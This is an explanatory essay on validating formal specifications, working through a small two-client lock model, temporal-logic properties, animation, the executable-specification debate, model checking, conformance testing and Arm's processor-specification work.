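# Validating formal specifications, and the requirements that testing and simulation cannot settle

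## What a formal specification says and what it means to validate one

Leslie Lamport's handbook *Specifying Systems* (2002) defines a specification as "a written description of what a system is supposed to do". A formal specification gives that description in a language with a mathematical meaning, so that a computer can derive consequences from it. Engineers write formal specifications mostly for systems whose failures are expensive or hard to reproduce, such as flight controls, medical devices, communication protocols and programs that run several processes at once.

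Formality removes ambiguity, but it does not make a specification right. Rushby (1993) makes this point at the start of his discussion of validation in *Formal Methods and the Certification of Critical Systems*, a report for the officials who certify American aircraft. Validation means checking that a specification describes what people wanted. No tool can compare the two directly, because what people wanted is not a formal object.

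### States, runs and a small model

A state consists of the values, at one moment, of everything the specification tracks. Lamport's *Chapter in Software Specification Methods* (2006) defines it as an assignment of values to variables. A run, also called a trace, behaviour or execution, is a sequence of states that the system passes through. Anyone watching a real system sees only a finite run, but a specification may allow endless ones because some systems, such as servers, have no natural last step.

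Suppose that two clients, A and B, share a lock that protects a file. A client asks for the lock, waits, holds it while using the file and then gives it back. A customer might set five requirements.

- R1: A and B never hold the lock together.
- R2: The lock eventually grants every request.
- R3: The lock grants every request within 50 milliseconds.
- R4: A's waiting time does not depend on whether B has asked.
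- R5: The lock loses fewer than one request in ten million.

The model is the part of a specification that fixes which starting states and which steps are possible. For the lock it takes a few lines, with `a` for what client A is doing and `b` for client B:

```
Variables    a, b    each is idle, waiting or holding
Start        a = idle and b = idle

Ask(A)       when a = idle                      a becomes waiting
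Grant(A)     when a = waiting and b ≠ holding   a becomes holding
Release(A)   when a = holding                   a becomes idle

Ask(B), Grant(B), Release(B)    the same, with a and b exchanged
```

Each step changes the one variable it names and leaves the other alone. The condition after "when" is a guard, in the vocabulary of Jacquot and Mashkoor (2018), in *The Role of Validation in Refinement-Based Formal Software Development*, who work with a modelling language called Event-B. A step may occur in any state where its guard holds, and where several guards hold the model leaves open which step comes next. That openness is deliberate. When both clients are waiting, either may get the lock, and a programmer could build a queue, a coin toss or a fixed priority for A without contradicting the model. (The fixed priority might leave B waiting for ever, which is R2's business.)

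One run of the model looks like this:

| Step | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| start | idle | idle |
| Ask(A) | waiting | idle |
| Ask(B) | waiting | waiting |
| Grant(A) | holding | waiting |
| Release(A) | idle | waiting |
| Grant(B) | idle | holding |
| Release(B) | idle | idle |

The last state equals the first, so the run can go on from there, along the same path or another, without end.

### Properties, and the requirements that are not properties

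A property is a requirement that each single run either meets or breaks. R1 and R2 are properties. To write them down, engineers commonly use temporal logic, which adds two operators to ordinary logic. The formula □P, read "always P", holds at a point in a run if P is true there and at every later point. The formula ◇P, read "eventually P", holds if P is true there or at some later point. With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", R1 becomes

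□ ¬(a = holding ∧ b = holding)

and R2, for client A, becomes

□ (a = waiting ⇒ ◇ (a = holding))

where ⇒ stands for "if ... then". At every point of the run, if A is waiting, then A holds the lock at some later point. A twin formula covers B. The inner operator sets no deadline, so a run in which A waits for a year and then gets the lock meets the requirement. The order of the operators matters as well: □◇P means that P keeps coming true, however far into the run one looks, while ◇□P means that from some point on P stays true for good.

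R1 is a safety property and R2 is a liveness property. Roughly, this means that a finite part of a run can show that R1 has been violated, but can never show that R2 has.

A customer would find nothing odd about any of the five requirements, but the remaining three do not fit the model as it stands. R3 needs a clock, and the model orders steps without giving them durations. R4 is a hyperproperty (a requirement on a set of runs taken together) rather than a property, because no single run breaks it. Checking it requires comparing A's wait in runs where B asked with A's wait in runs where B did not. R5 concerns a frequency, and the model has neither probabilities nor any step in which a request disappears.

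### What the model takes for granted

Of the three kinds of step, the lock performs only Grant, while the clients ask for the lock and release it. Lamport's chapter describes a run as a conceivable history of a universe that may contain the system. The lock's universe contains two clients, and the model restricts their behavior so that they ask only when idle and never release a lock they do not hold. These restrictions are environment assumptions, which are the assumptions a specification makes about everything outside the system.

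A specification may leave out some assumptions about its environment. This model does not require a client to release the lock. If A crashes while holding it, Release(A) never occurs and B waits forever, so no lock of this design can guarantee R2 without the clients' cooperation. R2 is false unless the specification includes the assumption that holders eventually release the lock.

Even R1, which mentions no time, can rest on an assumption about time. Rushby's example is Fischer's algorithm, in which several processes share a variable x that is 0 when the lock is free. A process that wants the lock

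1. waits until it reads x = 0,
2. writes its own number into x, within some maximum delay,
3. pauses for at least some minimum time, and
4. takes the lock if x still contains its number, and otherwise starts again.

No two processes ever hold the lock at the same time, provided that the maximum delay is shorter than the minimum pause. Without that condition, processes 1 and 2 can both take the lock. Both read 0. Process 1 writes 1, pauses, finds 1 and takes the lock. Process 2, which has been running slowly, then writes 2, pauses, finds 2 and takes the lock too. Rushby thought it far from obvious to most people that the algorithm works, and doubted that any amount of testing would make them more confident. His argument for it uses four short lemmas about elapsed time, and his colleague Shankar had checked it by machine.

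Other assumptions concern people. Jacquot and Mashkoor give the example of the cash machine. An engineer could completely specify the few inputs, outputs and conditions of a withdrawal without settling whether the card or the cash comes out first. The first machines gave the cash first. Later ones return the card first. Jacquot and Mashkoor think this is most probably because customers took their money and left their cards behind. Hardly anyone would have included human forgetfulness in a formal model, and they consider the problem nearly impossible to spot without validation.

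### Proving the wrong thing

Verification means checking a model or a program against an existing specification. Two questions from Barry Boehm, which GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* traces to 1984, distinguish it from validation. The question for validation is "am I building the right product?" and for verification it is "am I building the product right?" A mathematical proof can answer the verification question but not the validation question, because a program can provably satisfy a specification that describes the wrong thing.

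Rushby gives a tiny case. A program should compute the whole-number square root of x, and the specification requires that, given an x that is not negative, the program finish with

z² ≤ x and (z + 1)² > x.

This looks complete but omits the requirement that x keep its value. A program that ignores its input and sets x to 4 and z to 2 therefore satisfies it, since 4 ≤ 4 and 9 > 4. (The remark above that each step of the lock "leaves the other alone" closes the same gap.) Rushby also recalls early specifications of sorting that required the output to be in order but not to contain the same items as the input, so a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy them.

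A lock that never grants anything satisfies R1. A subtler mistake, which can look like extra caution, is to tighten the guard of Grant(A) from "b ≠ holding" to "b = idle", and that of Grant(B) likewise. R1 can still be proved, but once both clients are waiting, neither guard can hold and the system deadlocks. Jacquot and Mashkoor report that they often find they have written guards stronger than necessary, and that such errors are hard to find by reading.

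A flight guidance system, which computes an aircraft's pitch and roll commands, is a better test than these examples, which are so small that a careful reader might have noticed the problems. In *A Case for Specification Validation* (2008), Heimdahl describes a project with NASA and the avionics firm Rockwell Collins in which engineers turned a relatively mature set of English requirements into an executable model and more than 300 formal properties. One requirement, which he calls well-validated and non-controversial, was that pressing the heading switch selects heading mode if that mode is not already on. The model violated this requirement in two situations. A higher-priority event could arrive at the same moment and override the switch press. The system also has two identical halves, and the inactive one ignores the switch.

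In both situations the existing flight software behaved correctly, although no specification mentioned them, because the engineers who wrote it had filled the gaps from experience. A tool that built exactly what the wrong requirement described would have produced a worse system. By the end, the team had modified nearly all of the original English requirements. This is one project, reported by a participant who was arguing for more validation, but its requirements started out better than most.

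### Looking for errors before there is a program

Engineers who design, code and test by hand notice when a requirement makes no sense. Heimdahl calls this "collateral validation". Tools that generate code directly from a specification remove those engineers from the process, so an error in the specification passes into the product with nobody in a position to catch it. This is one reason to look for errors in the specification itself.

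Cost is an older reason to validate requirements early. Rushby cites data that Fairley presented in 1985 on the cost of correcting a faulty requirement. Compared with correcting it while the requirements are still being drawn up, the correction costs 5 times as much during design, 10 times as much during coding, 20 to 50 times as much at acceptance testing and 100 to 200 times as much once the system is in operation. Those multipliers come from the projects of their time and are no guide to a current budget. It is easier to believe that the cost rises with each stage, since there is more finished work to undo.

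An abstract algorithm is also easier to reason about than its implementation because it is shorter. Lamport (1993) was considering an implementation of about 5,000 lines of C and 500 of assembly code. He judged that reasoning about the C code alone would be a herculean task, but that people can reason about the one-page abstract algorithm. The lock model above is also an abstract algorithm, and a reader can hold all of it in mind at once, unlike a working lock server.

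Three kinds of tool do most of the searching. Simulation executes a sample of the runs a specification allows, so that people or programs can inspect them. Test generation derives inputs and expected outputs from the specification. Engineers can read these now for answers that look wrong, and run them against a program later. Model checking searches all the reachable states of a finite model for a run that breaks a property, and returns one as a counterexample if it exists.

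None of these tools removes the original difficulty. Engineers can verify a detailed design against the more abstract specification above it, but they have nothing formal to compare the topmost specification with. Rushby concluded that validating top-level specifications and assumptions does not lend itself to definitive proof, and that one can only probe them from various sides until satisfied. Opinions differ on what should count as satisfactory. Some hold that a specification is valid when the people who know the intended use watch it run and find that it does what they expect. Others emphasize stating what must never happen and having a tool search every reachable state for a violation. Still others accept no specification until someone has compared it with something outside it, such as a working system or a record of what that system did.

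## The first view: run the specification and compare it with what people expect

Customers can rarely list everything they want from a system, and few can read the formulas engineers use to specify it. But they can often tell that a system is doing something wrong when they see it run. Fuchs (1992), in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, centres his case for executable specifications on this point. He argues that only users know what they want, and that since validation can at most convince us that a specification is right, it makes no sense to give up any way of doing so.

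Users also judge some qualities that no formula captures. Fuchs points to user interfaces, which people accept or reject based on how the controls and timing feel. Gargantini and Riccobene, in *Automatic Model Driven Animation of SCR Specifications* (2003), add that a customer watching a panel of familiar dials and buttons doesn't need to know the notation behind it. One panel they mention imitates an aircraft cockpit.

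Suppose the lock's customer has approved requirements R1 to R5 and now watches a run of the model. A holds the lock while B waits. A releases the lock, immediately asks for it again and gets it, while B is still waiting. The customer may well object that B asked first. None of the five requirements covers the order in which clients are served (R2 requires only that B get the lock eventually), and the model doesn't record who asked first. The customer has therefore discovered a sixth requirement by watching the run. It conflicts with R4, which forbids A's wait from depending on B's requests, as it would if clients were served in order.

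### Stepping through a model by hand

Animation means stepping through a specification with a tool that shows the next possible states. ProB and Brama are two such tools for Event-B and related languages. Mashkoor and Jacquot (2009), in *Incorporating Animation in Stepwise Development of Formal Specification*, describe a session with Brama, and a session with ProB follows much the same course:

1. The user gives values to the model's constants, if it has any.
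2. The user starts the model with its initialisation, the only step on offer at that point.
3. The tool evaluates every guard and lists the steps that are now possible, beside the current value of each variable.
4. The user clicks on a step. The tool computes the new state and evaluates the guards again.

The session goes on until no step is possible, the run settles into a loop, the tool reports an error, or the user sees something that nobody intended. For the lock, it might begin like this:

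| Step clicked | a | b | Steps now possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | idle | idle | Ask(A), Ask(B) |
| Ask(A) | waiting | idle | Grant(A), Ask(B) |
| Ask(B) | waiting | waiting | Grant(A), Grant(B) |
| Grant(A) | holding | waiting | Release(A) |
| Release(A) | idle | waiting | Ask(A), Grant(B) |

Most of the value of animation is in the last column, which a printed run lacks. Grant(B) is missing from the fourth row, as R1 requires. Ask(A) appears in the last row, which is how A can overtake B. With the mistaken guards that deadlock the lock, the last column is empty after Ask(A) and Ask(B), so anyone who clicks those two obvious buttons finds the error.

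When steps carry values, an animator that lists every possible step must try all the combinations of values, as Stock, Vu and colleagues (2021) note in *IVOIRE*, a report on validating formal models. The lock never has more than two possible steps at a time, but a bank transfer of any whole amount up to a million would have a million. Brama avoids the long list by picking suitable values itself, so the user sees fewer of the possibilities.

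Stock and colleagues also recommend saving a session that went well. The tool can replay the saved run after each change to the model and check conditions that the engineer has attached to particular steps. If the replay fails, the model has lost some behavior that people had approved. The replay is automatic, but a person has to approve the original run.

### The dispute over executable specifications

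An animator can only run an executable specification, and people once openly disputed whether engineers should write specifications that way. In 1989, Ian Hayes and Cliff Jones argued against it in *Specifications are not (necessarily) executable*. Fuchs wrote his paper in reply and reduced their case to four arguments.

The main one concerns what a language can express. Hayes and Jones want a specification to state the properties that a result must have, without a method for finding it, and they hold that a language limited to what a computer can run forces the writer to include a method. They specify the whole-number square root by the same two inequalities as in Rushby's example, which don't show how to find the root. Fuchs translates them almost word for word into a logic language, in which a program consists of logical statements, and adds only a generator that produces 0, 1, 2 and so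 on until a number fits. For the root of 10 it stops at 3, because 9 ≤ 10 < 16. He specifies sorting in the same way, as a rearrangement of the list that is in order, and the computer tries rearrangements until it finds one that is. A list of ten different items has 3,628,800 rearrangements. Fuchs admits that such searches can be very slow, and shows how to speed this one up by rejecting a rearrangement as soon as its first few items are out of order.

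The specification of the greatest common divisor is harder to execute because it includes the condition that no larger common divisor exists. A computer that searched all the natural numbers for one would never finish. Fuchs stops the search at the first of the two numbers, since no divisor of a number is larger than the number itself. Hayes and Jones doubted that such a limit is always so easy to find. Fuchs grants this and suggests starting with an educated guess, which the tool can raise step by step. But a guess that is too low changes the specification, and the program would then return the greatest common divisor below the limit and appear to have worked.

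Fuchs does not translate everything. Hayes and Jones specify the approximate square root of x by requiring that some real number r exist with r² = x and lie within 0.01 of the answer. Fuchs objects that this does not tell anyone how to construct r and cannot even serve to test a proposed answer. An engineer could turn it into a test. For an answer z of at least 0.01 the condition amounts to

(z − 0.01)² < x < (z + 0.01)²,

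which a computer can check. But getting there takes some algebra, and Hayes and Jones had said that making a specification executable means reasoning about the problem first. Fuchs answers that specifications ought to be constructive anyway, which is a different claim from the one that his translations support.

Their second argument is that proving a general property is much more powerful than running single cases. Fuchs agrees that nobody can predict a system's general behavior from a finite number of tests, but he replies that tests of a specification come early, when mistakes are easy to fix, and deal with the customer's problem instead of a program's details. In a logic language, running a case is also a small proof, and if a question has finitely many answers, the computer can list them and show that there are no others.

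Hayes and Jones also fear that an executable specification narrows the programmer's choices, by producing one result where several would do or by tempting programmers to copy its algorithm. Only some languages limit the results in this way. Fuchs's specification returns both correct orders when given the records (2, b), (2, c) and (1, a) to sort by number. An animator that lists Grant(A) and Grant(B) side by side also keeps the choice open. Fuchs's only response to the concern about copying is that the few decisions in an executable specification can be revised. He may be right, but he offers no evidence about what programmers do with such a specification.

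The last argument is that engineers can verify a program more easily against an abstract specification than against an executable one with its own data structures. Fuchs concedes that execution contributes little here. He proposes instead deriving the program from the specification in small steps that each preserve its meaning, so that nothing remains to verify.

The two sides eventually agree on a good deal, including the limits of testing, and still differ mostly in their priorities. Fuchs considers incorrect software a more serious problem than any lack of expressive power in specification languages, so he accepts some loss of abstraction to be able to run the specification and watch how it behaves. Later tools also reduced that loss. *agile specifications* (2009) returned to the claim that declarative specifications could not be executed, and judged that two decades of advances might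 make it possible to run programs that contain them.

### What rewriting a specification costs

Many specifications still do not run as written. Mashkoor and Jacquot observed that a correct specification may be impossible to animate, while an incorrect one may run. They thought that most well-written specifications probably cannot be animated, because early specifications are supposed to be abstract. Brama evaluates "for all x" by going through every x, so it needs finite sets. It also fails on some sets defined by nested conditions, and on functions defined by a formula outside the step that uses them.

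Mashkoor and Jacquot collected ten rules for rewriting such passages. Some do little harm, such as copying a function's formula into each place that uses the function, but others change what the model accepts. For example, one specification defined a set of lists, where a list of length n has an item at every position from 1 to n. Brama could not compute this set, so one rule replaces it with a larger set that also includes lists with gaps, such as a third item but no second. The tool no longer excludes these, so the user has to enter only lists without gaps.

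Proof is what engineers most often lose when they rewrite a specification so that it can run, because the new version may lack facts that the proofs relied on. They then have two versions, one they can prove things about and one they can run. The customer approves the one that runs, and that approval applies to the other only as far as the two behave alike. To show that they do, Mashkoor and Jacquot rely on a careful written argument for each rule, which no machine has checked.

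Mashkoor and Jacquot verify first and animate afterwards, because their arguments often depend on the original having already passed its proofs and because they see no point in validating a specification that nobody could verify. Gargantini and Riccobene recommend animating first and reserving proof for specifications in which the designers already have some confidence. Their order is better for a model like the lock, which runs as it stands, because proving five theorems about the faulty guards before clicking Ask(A) and Ask(B) would waste effort. Mashkoor and Jacquot have a reason to verify first when a model has to be rewritten before it runs.

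### Letting a computer choose the steps

A person can click through perhaps a few dozen runs in an afternoon. In random simulation, a computer picks each step instead, choosing at random from the possible ones. Stock and colleagues describe a form in which the engineer also attaches times and probabilities to the steps and has the computer produce many runs. The engineer can then use statistics to estimate a frequency such as the one in R5, provided the probabilities are right.

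Gargantini and Riccobene object to random animation because it produces a huge number of scenarios, of which only a few can expose a serious fault, and somebody has to review them all. If a requirement has been written down, as R1 has, a program can check it in every state of a million runs. But a person has to review the runs to find requirements that nobody has thought of yet, since no program would have flagged that B was first. People can review only a limited number of runs, so a few well-chosen ones are more useful for this purpose than many random ones.

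### Asking a model checker for a test

Gargantini and Riccobene use a model checker to choose the runs. The engineer specifies a situation worth seeing and claims that it never occurs, and the model checker searches for a run that disproves the claim. The technique comes from earlier work on test generation, to which Gargantini and Constance Heitmeyer contributed in 1999.

For the lock, the situation might be that B waits while A holds. The false claim, known as a trap property, is

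□ ¬(a = holding ∧ b = waiting).

The model checker explores the model from its initial state and returns a counterexample, such as Ask(A), Grant(A), Ask(B), which serves as the test. A customer can watch this run in an animator, and a programmer can later send the two requests to the finished lock and check that only A gets it.

The situations can come from the specification itself. A requirement of the form "if P then Q" yields two runs. One ends with P true, so that the viewer can see whether Q is also true, and the other ends with Q false, so that the viewer can see whether P is also false. Gargantini and Riccobene also derive a situation from each entry in the tables that define the system's behavior. Their example is a simplified control system that injects coolant into a nuclear reactor when the water pressure falls too low, unless the operator has blocked the injection. The table for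 the operator's override gives five situations. In one of them, the operator switches the block on while the pressure is too low and the reset switch is off.

Sometimes the model checker finds no counterexample. It may have run out of time or memory, in which case the designer learns little. If it has searched the whole model, it has proved that the situation cannot arise, and the designer must decide whether it should be impossible. For example, when the tool is asked for a step in which A gets the lock while B is also waiting, using the earlier lock with the mistaken guards, it reports that no such step exists, which is more useful to the designer than a test would have been.

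A test derived from a specification can have the wrong expected result. Liu, in *Validating Formal Specifications using Testing-Based Specification Animation*, also derives tests this way, by pairing each case of a step's precondition with each case of its result. For a cash withdrawal, this gives one test in which the account covers the amount and the machine pays out, and another in which the account does not cover it and the machine shows a message. Both expected results come from the specification, so if one is wrong, a program that passes the test has reproduced the mistake. A person has to check the expected results before a programmer relies on them, which is why Liu first presents the tests to users as an animation.

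### Comparing a program with its model

Once a program exists, an engineer needs to know what counts as agreement between its behavior and the model's. In 1996, Jan Tretmans published an influential definition called ioco, for input-output conformance. It treats the program as a closed box that receives inputs and sends outputs. For the lock, requests and releases are inputs and grants are outputs. Silence also counts as an output, and it means that the program will send nothing until it receives another input.

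Let σ be any sequence of inputs, outputs and silences that the model m allows, and write out(m after σ) for the outputs that the model allows next. A program p conforms to m if, for every such σ,

out(p after σ) ⊆ out(m after σ).

In words, whatever the program can do next, the model must allow. Here are four cases for the lock:

| Observed so far | What the model allows next |
|---|---|
| nothing | silence |
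| A asks | grant to A |
| A asks, B asks | grant to A or grant to B |
| A asks, A gets the lock, B asks | silence |

A program that always serves A first conforms, since it does one of the two things permitted in the third row. A program that grants B the lock in the fourth row does not conform. Neither does a program that never grants anything, because it is silent in the second row, where silence is not permitted. So ioco rules out the useless lock that satisfies R1. This is a stricter interpretation of the model than before, because the model merely permits Grant(A) once A is waiting, whereas under ioco a program that stays silent there is faulty. If a client asks twice in a row, ioco requires nothing, because the model contains no such sequence.

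A tester who has received no grant after one second cannot know whether the lock is silent or slow, so in practice the tester picks a time limit and records silence when it expires. Suppose the limit is one second and the lock takes two. In the second row, the tester will fail a lock that was about to answer. In the fourth row, the tester will pass a faulty lock that grants B the file after the tester has recorded silence. Tretmans's theory assumes that the limit is well chosen, but the model has no clock and cannot supply it, so the limit has to come from knowledge of the program or its hardware.

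### A small experiment on animation

Direct evidence that animation finds more errors than careful reading is thin. Liu reported an experiment in 2016 on the specification of a Japanese railway card, with eight operations such as registering a card, charging it and entering a station. The specification contained 156 deliberately inserted faults. Two groups looked for them, and the aim was to compare animation with review. The results stand in four columns, S1 and S2 under Group A and S3 and S4 under Group B:

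| | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | A | A | B | B |
| Faults found | 148 | 93 | 85 | 13 |
| Share of 156 | 95% | 60% | 54% | 8% |

Liu concludes that the method of choosing tests was effective, which suggests that Group A did the animating, but the slides do not label the groups or explain the letters. Each column is probably one participant, which would mean the experiment had four. The two in Group A differ by 55 faults and the two in Group B by 72, while S2 and S3, from different groups, differ by 8. With so few people, differences in skill could account for the whole result.

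Inserted faults are also a limited test of validation, because someone has changed a specification that was presumably right, and a participant who knows the requirements can notice the change. The lock model that lets A overtake B contains no such change. This experiment did not test whether animation helps people find requirements that nobody wrote down, which is the more important question.

### Arm runs its processor specification

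A much larger trial comes from Arm, whose processor architecture is in most mobile phones. Reid's *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM® v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* describes five years of work to make the company's official specifications executable. They cover the A-class architecture, for machines with full operating systems, and the M-class, for small controllers. The documents run to more than 6,000 pages and include over 50,000 lines of what Arm called pseudocode, a notation for human readers that no computer had executed.

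Preparing the text for execution already exposed problems. The first cleanup changed about 12% of the lines, mostly to fix slips that would confuse a tool but rarely a person. In some places, though, the specification had a comment where it needed code. Turning these innocent-looking comments into code was often complicated and revealed cases that nobody had settled. Reid's team added another 8,190 lines before everything ran.

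The team then ran the specification through the test programs Arm uses on its processors. Each program checks its own result and prints whether it passed. Engineers had been writing their expectations into these programs for years, whereas customers have vague expectations that must be drawn out by showing them things. The main A-class suite has over 11,000 programs, which execute more than 2.5 billion instructions. At the simulator's original speed of a few hundred instructions a second, one pass on a single machine would have taken months. At the 5,000 a second the team eventually reached, it takes just under six days.

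Both specifications passed all the tests of ordinary instructions, and the M-class one also passed all the tests of system features. The A-class specification passed 99% of the memory tests and 98% of the tests for switching between 32-bit and 64-bit programs. These figures exclude the tests for debugging and for several processors working together, which make up just under half of the total.

A failed test shows only that the specification and the test disagree, so someone with authority has to decide which is wrong. In one case, the English text and the pseudocode disagreed. The test had originally followed the pseudocode, but an engineer had changed it to match Arm's reference simulator, which followed the English. When the specification failed that test, the team asked the architects, who ruled that the pseudocode was right. Arm then corrected the English, the test and the simulator.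 Many of the M-class tests also depended on behavior that every processor so far had shown but that the architecture does not guarantee.

Arm's engineers also tested with random sequences of instructions. These have no expected answer, so the engineers ran the same sequence on the specification and on a simulator and compared the records. This revealed an error in an instruction that reports who may access a memory location.

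The most valuable findings concerned the new security features of the M-class. The team extended the simulator to record which data each result depended on, and looked for ways protected data could reach unprotected programs. One set of tests covered every combination of starting mode, final mode and use of certain registers during an interruption. Some of the errors they found were in the wording of the specification. The runs also revealed possible attacks that the architects had not considered, which meant that some errors were in the architects' intentions, the kind that validation is meant to find.

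### Runs that nobody tried

All that testing missed an error that concerned instructions whose effect the architecture leaves almost entirely open. Arm's processors can make an instruction conditional, so that it takes effect only if some condition holds. Reid's team had assumed that an instruction of the open kind does nothing when its condition fails. The architects had recently decided otherwise, and left its effect open in that case as well. Useful tests for such instructions are very hard to write, since nearly any outcome is acceptable. The misunderstanding came to light only when a model checker compared the specification with the design of a processor. (Arm later searched the specification itself for broken rules, which is the approach of the second view.)

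Random simulation can miss an error even in a specification as small as the lock's. Suppose that an engineer responds to the customer's complaint by adding a rule that once A has overtaken B ten times in a row, the next grant must go to B. Suppose also that the new step lacks the guard that checks whether A still holds the lock, so R1 fails as soon as the rule applies. When A holds the lock and B is waiting, A must release it. Then either A asks again or B gets the lock. If the computer picks evenly between the possible steps, A asks again first half the time, and the next grant then goes to A half the time. Each overtaking therefore has a probability of 1/4, and ten in a row have a probability of 1/4¹⁰, or about one in a million. A thousand runs of ordinary length would almost certainly all pass.

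In real use, a busy client A that asks again as soon as it finishes might reach the same state within a second. The simulation chose evenly between steps for convenience, and that choice is not evidence of how clients behave. A model checker could immediately find a run that triggers the new rule, but only if an engineer already suspected the rule and thought to check it.

Sampling for longer helps little, because the number of possible runs grows so quickly with their length. Even the original lock, without the extra rule, has 15,625,000 different runs of thirty steps, though they pass through only eight states.

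## The second view: state what must never happen and search every state

A tool that records which states it has visited can cover all 15,625,000 of those runs, and every longer one, by checking eight states. Under the second view, which relies on this kind of search, a specification is valid once the search has found no violation of the rules that must always hold.

After getting Arm's specifications to run, Reid turned to such rules because he found that executable specifications describe existing behavior well but overall properties badly, especially what must never happen (*Formal validation of the Arm v8-M specification*, 2017). An engineer who adds a feature can therefore break a basic guarantee without anybody noticing. The lock's rule about ten overtakings is an addition of this kind. It breaks R1, which was on the customer's list before the rule existed.

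### Searching by state

To check R1, a model checker starts from the initial state, takes every possible step and records each new state it reaches. It then repeats this from the new states until it finds no more.

| Steps from the start | New states (a, b) |
|---|---|
| 0 | idle, idle |
| 1 | waiting, idle; idle, waiting |
| 2 | holding, idle; waiting, waiting; idle, holding |
| 3 | holding, waiting; waiting, holding |
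| 4 | none |

R1 is true in all eight states, so no run of any length can break it. Engineers call a condition that is true in every reachable state an invariant. (A violation of R2 is an endless run and not a bad state, so R2 needs a different search.)

The faulty overtaking rule adds a counter that goes from 0 to 10. That gives at most 8 × 11 = 88 states in which R1 holds, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second. Because the search proceeds in rounds, the first violation it finds is one of the shortest, here 31 steps long. B asks for the lock, then A asks and gets it. A releases the lock, asks again and gets it back nine times, and then the new step gives the lock to B while A still holds it. The search finds this violation without anyone having to suspect the new rule, but someone does have to write down R1 first.

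### When there are too many states

With n clients, the lock has (n + 2) × 2ⁿ⁻¹ reachable states. Either nobody holds the lock and each client is idle or waiting, or one client holds it and each of the others is idle or waiting.

| Clients | Reachable states |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 20 |
| 10 | 6,144 |
| 20 | 11,534,336 |
| 30 | 17,179,869,184 |

This growth is called state explosion, and modest additions to a model can cause it. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a design for networks that combine data from many computers in transit, reports the results of checking one operation in two modes. The model of the simpler mode has 1,222 lines and 901,703 states, and took 20 seconds to check. The model of the other mode has 1,741 lines and 439,476,508 states, and took 146 minutes. At that speed, about 50,000 states a second, checking a lock with thirty clients would take four days, and checking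 one with forty clients would take more than fourteen years.

The usual remedy is to leave details out of the model. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to write models of existing programs, and the rules to be checked determine how much detail each model includes. For Papaya, a lookup table that several processes can use at once, one rule was that no entry may get lost. The model therefore includes the table's slots, but it omits the function that assigns entries to slots because no rule depends on it.

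For R1, it does not matter which clients are waiting. A smaller model could track only how many clients wait, w, and how many hold the lock, h. With thirty clients, it has 61 reachable states instead of 17 billion, and h is never more than 1. To transfer that result to the full model, someone has to show that the starting states correspond and that the small model can match every step of the full one. Here, a request raises w by one, a grant moves one client from w to h and happens only when h is 0, and a release lowers h by one. Such a correspondence is called a simulation relation, which is unrelated to random simulation. Ishibashi and Ogata (2026), in *Combining model checking with simulation-based techniques for protocol verification*, chain two of them. The first relates a protocol with too many states to a simpler one, and the second relates that one to a third, which a tool can search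 completely. They had to construct the simpler models by hand.

Engineers can also set limits. *TraceFix* (2026), a tool that checks how AI agents coordinate through locks and messages, limits the number of messages in each queue. Within the limits, the model checker tries every order of events. A run that would exceed a limit counts as a violation, so the tool cannot silently ignore it.

A different kind of limit applies to the number of steps. In bounded model checking, a tool writes all runs of a given length as one formula and passes it to a solver, which is a program that looks for values that make a formula true. To look for a violation after exactly 31 steps, the formula is

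Start(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(s₃₀, s₃₁) ∧ ¬R1(s₃₁).

If the solver finds values for s₀ to s₃₁, they are a counterexample. The solver never lists the states, so it can sometimes handle models with far too many to list. But an engineer who had stopped at thirty steps would have approved the faulty overtaking rule, so a separate argument is needed to show that the bound is large enough. For the original lock, three steps are enough because no state is further than that from the start.

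### Why three servers do not stand for four

Suppose the lock runs on several servers so that it survives the failure of one. Each server votes once, for one client, and a client takes the lock when it has two votes. With three servers and two clients, a model checker finds no violation of R1 in any state, since two holders would need four votes. With four servers, two can vote for each client, and both clients then take the lock. The programmer meant to require a majority but wrote 2, and no search with three servers could reveal the mistake because two is a majority of three.

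The result for *EPIC* has similar limits. In its model, each client sends three packets and the network loses at most one, so the search does not cover cases where the network loses a second packet.

A result for every number of servers requires a proof, usually by induction. The engineer looks for a condition I such that

1. I holds in every starting state,
2. if I holds before a step, it holds after the step, and
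3. I implies the rule.

For the lock with n clients, R1 can serve as I. No client holds the lock at the start. Asking for the lock adds no holder, releasing it removes one, and a grant happens only when no other client holds the lock. These facts prove R1 for any number of clients.

For most rules, I must be stronger than the rule itself. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from etcd, a widely used data store whose servers elect a leader for each term. The rule is that no two servers lead in the same term. In a state with one leader and a candidate that also has a majority of the votes for that term, the rule is true, but the next step can make the candidate a second leader, so part 2 fails. This state can never arise, but the rule does not exclude it. The stronger condition is that every leader has votes from a majority and each server votes for at most one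 candidate per term. Any two majorities have a server in common, and that server voted for only one candidate, so a term can have at most one leader.

Finding I is the hard part. The best AI agent that Cheng and colleagues tested, running GPT-6.1 Sol, completed 31 of 70 proofs. It could use a model checker to test candidates for I. Small instances are useful here because a counterexample with three servers is enough to reject a candidate. The same team also proved properties of several database protocols that engineers had model checked heavily but never proved.

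### Arm's rules for its own specification

Reid's work at Arm on the specification of the M-class, the company's small controllers, is the most detailed case of engineers applying this view to a specification that others had already tested. *Who guards the guards?* (2017) reports the work, and his thesis, *Defining interfaces between hardware and software* (2019), reprints the paper.

Reid took rules from the prose of Arm's manual, recently discovered bugs and conversations with the architects. Many of the manual's rules repeated the formal text in English, and he found these of little use because a mistake in one version was likely to be in the other. He ended up with 38 invariants and 23 properties, where "property" has the narrower meaning of a rule about a single step. One invariant is that the processor is never both halted by a debugger and in lockup, the state in which it stops because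 it cannot report a fault. One property is that the processor leaves lockup only in a step when it is reset, is halted by a debugger or takes an exception, such as an interrupt.

A processor has too many states to list, so Reid relied on induction. He used a solver to show that the invariants hold after a power-on reset, and that if they hold before a step, the invariants and properties all hold after it. A solver accepts only formulas, so his program had to turn the entire specification into one. It unrolled every loop, copied each function into the places that use it and replaced assignments with expressions. The 15,000 lines became about 500,000, or 750,000 with the security features switched on.

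| | Security features off | Security features on |
|---|---|---|
| Invariants proved after reset | 38 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Invariants proved after a step | 36 of 38 | 33 of 38 |
| Properties proved after a step | 21 of 23 | 19 of 23 |
| Properties that failed | 1 | 2 |
| Invariants that ran out of time | 2 | 5 |
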